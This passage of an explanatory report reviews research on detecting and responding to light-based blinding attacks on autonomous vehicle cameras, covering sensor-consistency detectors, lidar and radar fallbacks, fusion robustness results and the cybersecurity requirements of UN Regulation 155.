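A car that cannot prevent blinding may still be able to detect it and rely less on the affected camera. *Autonomous Vehicles Camera Blinding Attack Detection Using Sequence Modelling and Predictive Analytics* (D H and Ansari, 2020) proposed a neural network that predicts the next video frame. If the real frame differs too much from the prediction, the system reports an attack. The abstract describes the detection as successful but gives no accuracy or false-alarm rate.

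This method needs only one camera and should easily detect a lamp that comes on suddenly. A steady lamp could be harder to detect because, after a few frames, it is part of the video the network uses to make its predictions. The predicted and real frames may then match again even though the lamp still hides part of the road. Sudden harmless changes, such as oncoming headlights after a bend, could cause false alarms.

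Zhang and colleagues instead compared several sensors with one another. Two cameras side by side see an object at slightly different positions in their pictures, and this shift, called the disparity, gives the object's distance:

z = f b / d

Here z is the distance, f is the focal length in pixels, b is the spacing between the cameras and d is the disparity in pixels. With a lidar and two cameras, or with three cameras, the method can produce two disparity maps of the same view. It counts a pixel as inconsistent if the maps differ at that pixel by more than 3 pixels and more than 5 per cent. If the share of inconsistent pixels exceeds a threshold, the method reports an attack.

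The researchers tested this on 1,000 sets of recordings from KITTI, a public collection of driving data, after adding bright spots to the camera pictures and false points to the lidar data. With three cameras, fewer than 10 per cent of the pixels were inconsistent in nearly all undisturbed cases, while more than 12.5 per cent were inconsistent in 99 per cent of attacks. A simpler method, which compared the objects each sensor detected, caught only 60 to 67 per cent of attacks.

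The next table compares these results with those of a 2026 experiment on a small robotic car.

| Test | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, lidar and two cameras | 99.89% | Set to 1% |
| Zhang and colleagues, three cameras | 99.97% | Set to 1% |
| Robotic car, whole dataset | 89.4% | About 22% |
| Robotic car, separate threshold test | 100% | 3.98% |

Zhang and colleagues used recordings without attacks to set the threshold for their chosen false-alarm rate. The rate could be higher on roads or in weather unlike those in the recordings.

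The digital spots were also large. In a further test, the method detected few spots that covered 5 to 15 per cent of the picture, and its detection rate passed 90 per cent only when the spots covered 23.7 per cent. In the earlier stray-light model, the white patch around a 1,000-candela lamp at night covers about 9 per cent of the picture from 2 metres and 0.09 per cent from 20 metres, so the method would probably miss most LEDs at realistic distances.

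Zhang and colleagues considered this acceptable because the detector YOLOv3 still found cars well with the smaller spots. But they measured its average precision over all the cars in the pictures, and that figure can stay high even when YOLOv3 misses the one car behind the spot.

A real lamp could also defeat the three-camera version. Its position in each picture would match its true distance, so the pictures might be consistent with one another even while the lamp hid the scene behind it. Lidar gives a more independent check.

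The researchers also tried to identify which sensor was affected. With one lidar and three cameras, they were right in about 98 per cent of cases. However, with these four sensors the method allows for at most one being affected, and a wide LED beam could easily reach two of the cameras.

Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026), in *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, shone a wide-beam laser at the depth camera of a QCar, a small robotic car used for research. The camera measures distances. They collected 88,976 samples of driving data, about half of them during attacks, and trained seven kinds of model to distinguish attack samples from normal ones. The best model, a random forest, combines many decision trees and was 83.8 per cent accurate. It detected 89.4 per cent of the attack samples, and 80.1 per cent of its alarms were correct, which implies that it raised a false alarm for about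 22 per cent of normal samples.

In a separate test of the alarm threshold, the random forest missed none of 13,902 attack samples and raised false alarms for 155 of 3,893 normal ones. Tsai and colleagues do not explain why it did so much better in this test than on the whole dataset. The whole-dataset results are more reliable because they cover far more normal driving.

Even the lower false-alarm rate would be a problem if the car reacted to every alarm. At ten checks a second, a rate of 3.98 per cent means a false alarm about every 2.5 seconds, and 22 per cent means about two a second. Waiting for several alarms in a row would remove many of these but delay the response to real blinding.

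### What lidar and radar can replace

Lidar and radar do not depend on light from the scene. The lidar that Petit and colleagues tested uses laser pulses at 905 nanometres, where a white LED emits almost nothing, and radar uses radio waves. Both can detect a vehicle ahead while a lamp blinds the camera, but they cannot do everything the camera does.

| Information | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to a vehicle ahead | Yes | Yes |
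| Speed of that vehicle | From successive measurements | Yes, directly |
| Pedestrian | Usually, from shape and movement | Less reliably |
| Kerb or road edge | Yes, if it has a distinct shape | Poorly |
| Lane markings | Partly, because paint reflects the pulses | No |
| Words or numbers on a sign | Not reliably | No |
| Colour of a traffic light | No | No |

A stored map can supply some of the missing information, such as speed limits, but it may be out of date and cannot show whether a traffic light is red. Traffic lights could send their state by radio, though Kühr and colleagues note that researchers have hardly explored the security benefits of doing so.

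Adding a second type of sensor does not guarantee that the software can manage without the first. Qingzhao Zhang, Luo and colleagues surveyed 121 papers in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* and argue that a sensor error matters only if it survives fusion, the step that combines the sensors' data, and then changes what the vehicle does. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that camera errors often survive fusion.

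In tests of five models that combine cameras with radar, using the nuScenes recordings, blurring or distorting the camera pictures greatly reduced performance, although the radar data stayed intact. With the strongest Gaussian blur, the mean average precision of an object detector called CRN fell from 0.473 to 0.353. The average error of one model that estimates distances rose about fivefold.

Damaging the radar data had much less effect. Removing 70 per cent of the radar points lowered CRN's score from 0.575 to 0.559. The researchers do not explain why the starting score differs between the two tests. The detectors typically use the camera to propose objects, then keep only the radar points that match those proposals. If the camera misses a car, the detector may therefore discard the radar points that could have revealed it.

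CRN's scores may understate the loss in the blinded direction. Zhou and colleagues altered only the pictures from the front camera, one of six in nuScenes. Several very different kinds of strong blur all left CRN with a score of about 0.35, possibly because it had lost nearly all useful information from the front and most of the remaining score came from the other five views.

The study did not include blinding. Its numbers do not apply directly to blinding because blur spreads detail across the picture, while saturation destroys it in one area. The models' dependence on the camera is still a problem in both cases. The 2025 flashlight simulations also suggest this, since some planning failures persisted even with lidar.

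Zhou and colleagues recommend that the software estimate how reliable each sensor is, check the sensors against each other and switch to a reduced mode when one fails. They did not build or test such a system. The extra sensors add cost and can be attacked too. Petit and colleagues, for example, made a lidar detect walls that did not exist.

### Slowing down and stopping

Once a car has detected blinding, it could warn the driver, slow down or stop. Petit and colleagues describe a "minimal risk condition", in which an automated car stops safely on the shoulder, but they also list forcing a car into this condition as a possible motive for an attack. A car that stopped at every suspicious flash would be easy to disrupt and could cause a rear-end collision.

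A full stop is often a poor response to a lamp beside the road. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car reaches a lamp 20 metres ahead in about 0.7 seconds, while a gentle stop at 2 metres per second squared takes about 14 seconds and 190 metres. Slowing down and relying briefly on lidar, radar and recent camera images may be safer. A lamp on another vehicle is harder to handle because it can stay at the same distance for much longer. The car would then have to find the shoulder without a clear view from its front camera.

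Tsai and colleagues tested a switch to backup software on the QCar, but only as a response to tampering with its object detector. The car detected the change within 0.03 seconds, restored the correct files and later stopped at a stop sign. This worked because the camera was still producing good pictures. If the camera were blinded, backup software that used it would have the same gap in its view as the main software, so a useful fallback needs another source of information. None of the LED experiments tested a car that slowed down or stopped in response to blinding.

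### What the regulations require

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets cybersecurity rules for approving new vehicle types in the countries that apply it, including EU countries. A manufacturer must assess the risks to each vehicle type, introduce proportionate protection and test it before approval. The vehicle also needs measures to detect and prevent attacks and to record data for investigation. After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protection still works.

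The regulation's list of threats includes "manipulation of the information collected by a sensor". Its example is a magnet that interferes with a sensor on the gearbox, and the list does not mention cameras or bright light. The entry could cover a lamp aimed at a camera, but it appears under physical manipulation of the vehicle's systems, which may suggest tampering with the hardware. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so they cannot ignore blinding just because it is not listed.

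The regulation suggests that comparing data from different sources, as Zhang and colleagues' method does, could reduce attacks on sensors. But it suggests this for other threats, such as falsified mileage or speed data. It doesn't specify how bright a light a camera must withstand or how quickly blinding must be detected.

ISO/SAE 21434 is an engineering standard for managing cybersecurity risks in road vehicles. It describes how to identify threats, rate how feasible and harmful they are, and decide how to treat them, without prescribing particular technical solutions. Regulation 155 cites the standard in a footnote as an example of the risk-assessment knowledge that approval staff need, but does not require manufacturers to follow it. The regulation's interpretation document also refers to the standard, and in 2022 SAE International proposed updating those references, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

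Under this approach, an attack that uses a cheap lamp and needs little expertise should rate as highly feasible, so the overall risk depends largely on how much harm the manufacturer expects. For approval, the authorities have to test a sample vehicle, but they concentrate on the risks that the assessment rates as high. If a manufacturer rates blinding as a low risk, they may approve the car without testing its cameras against a lamp.
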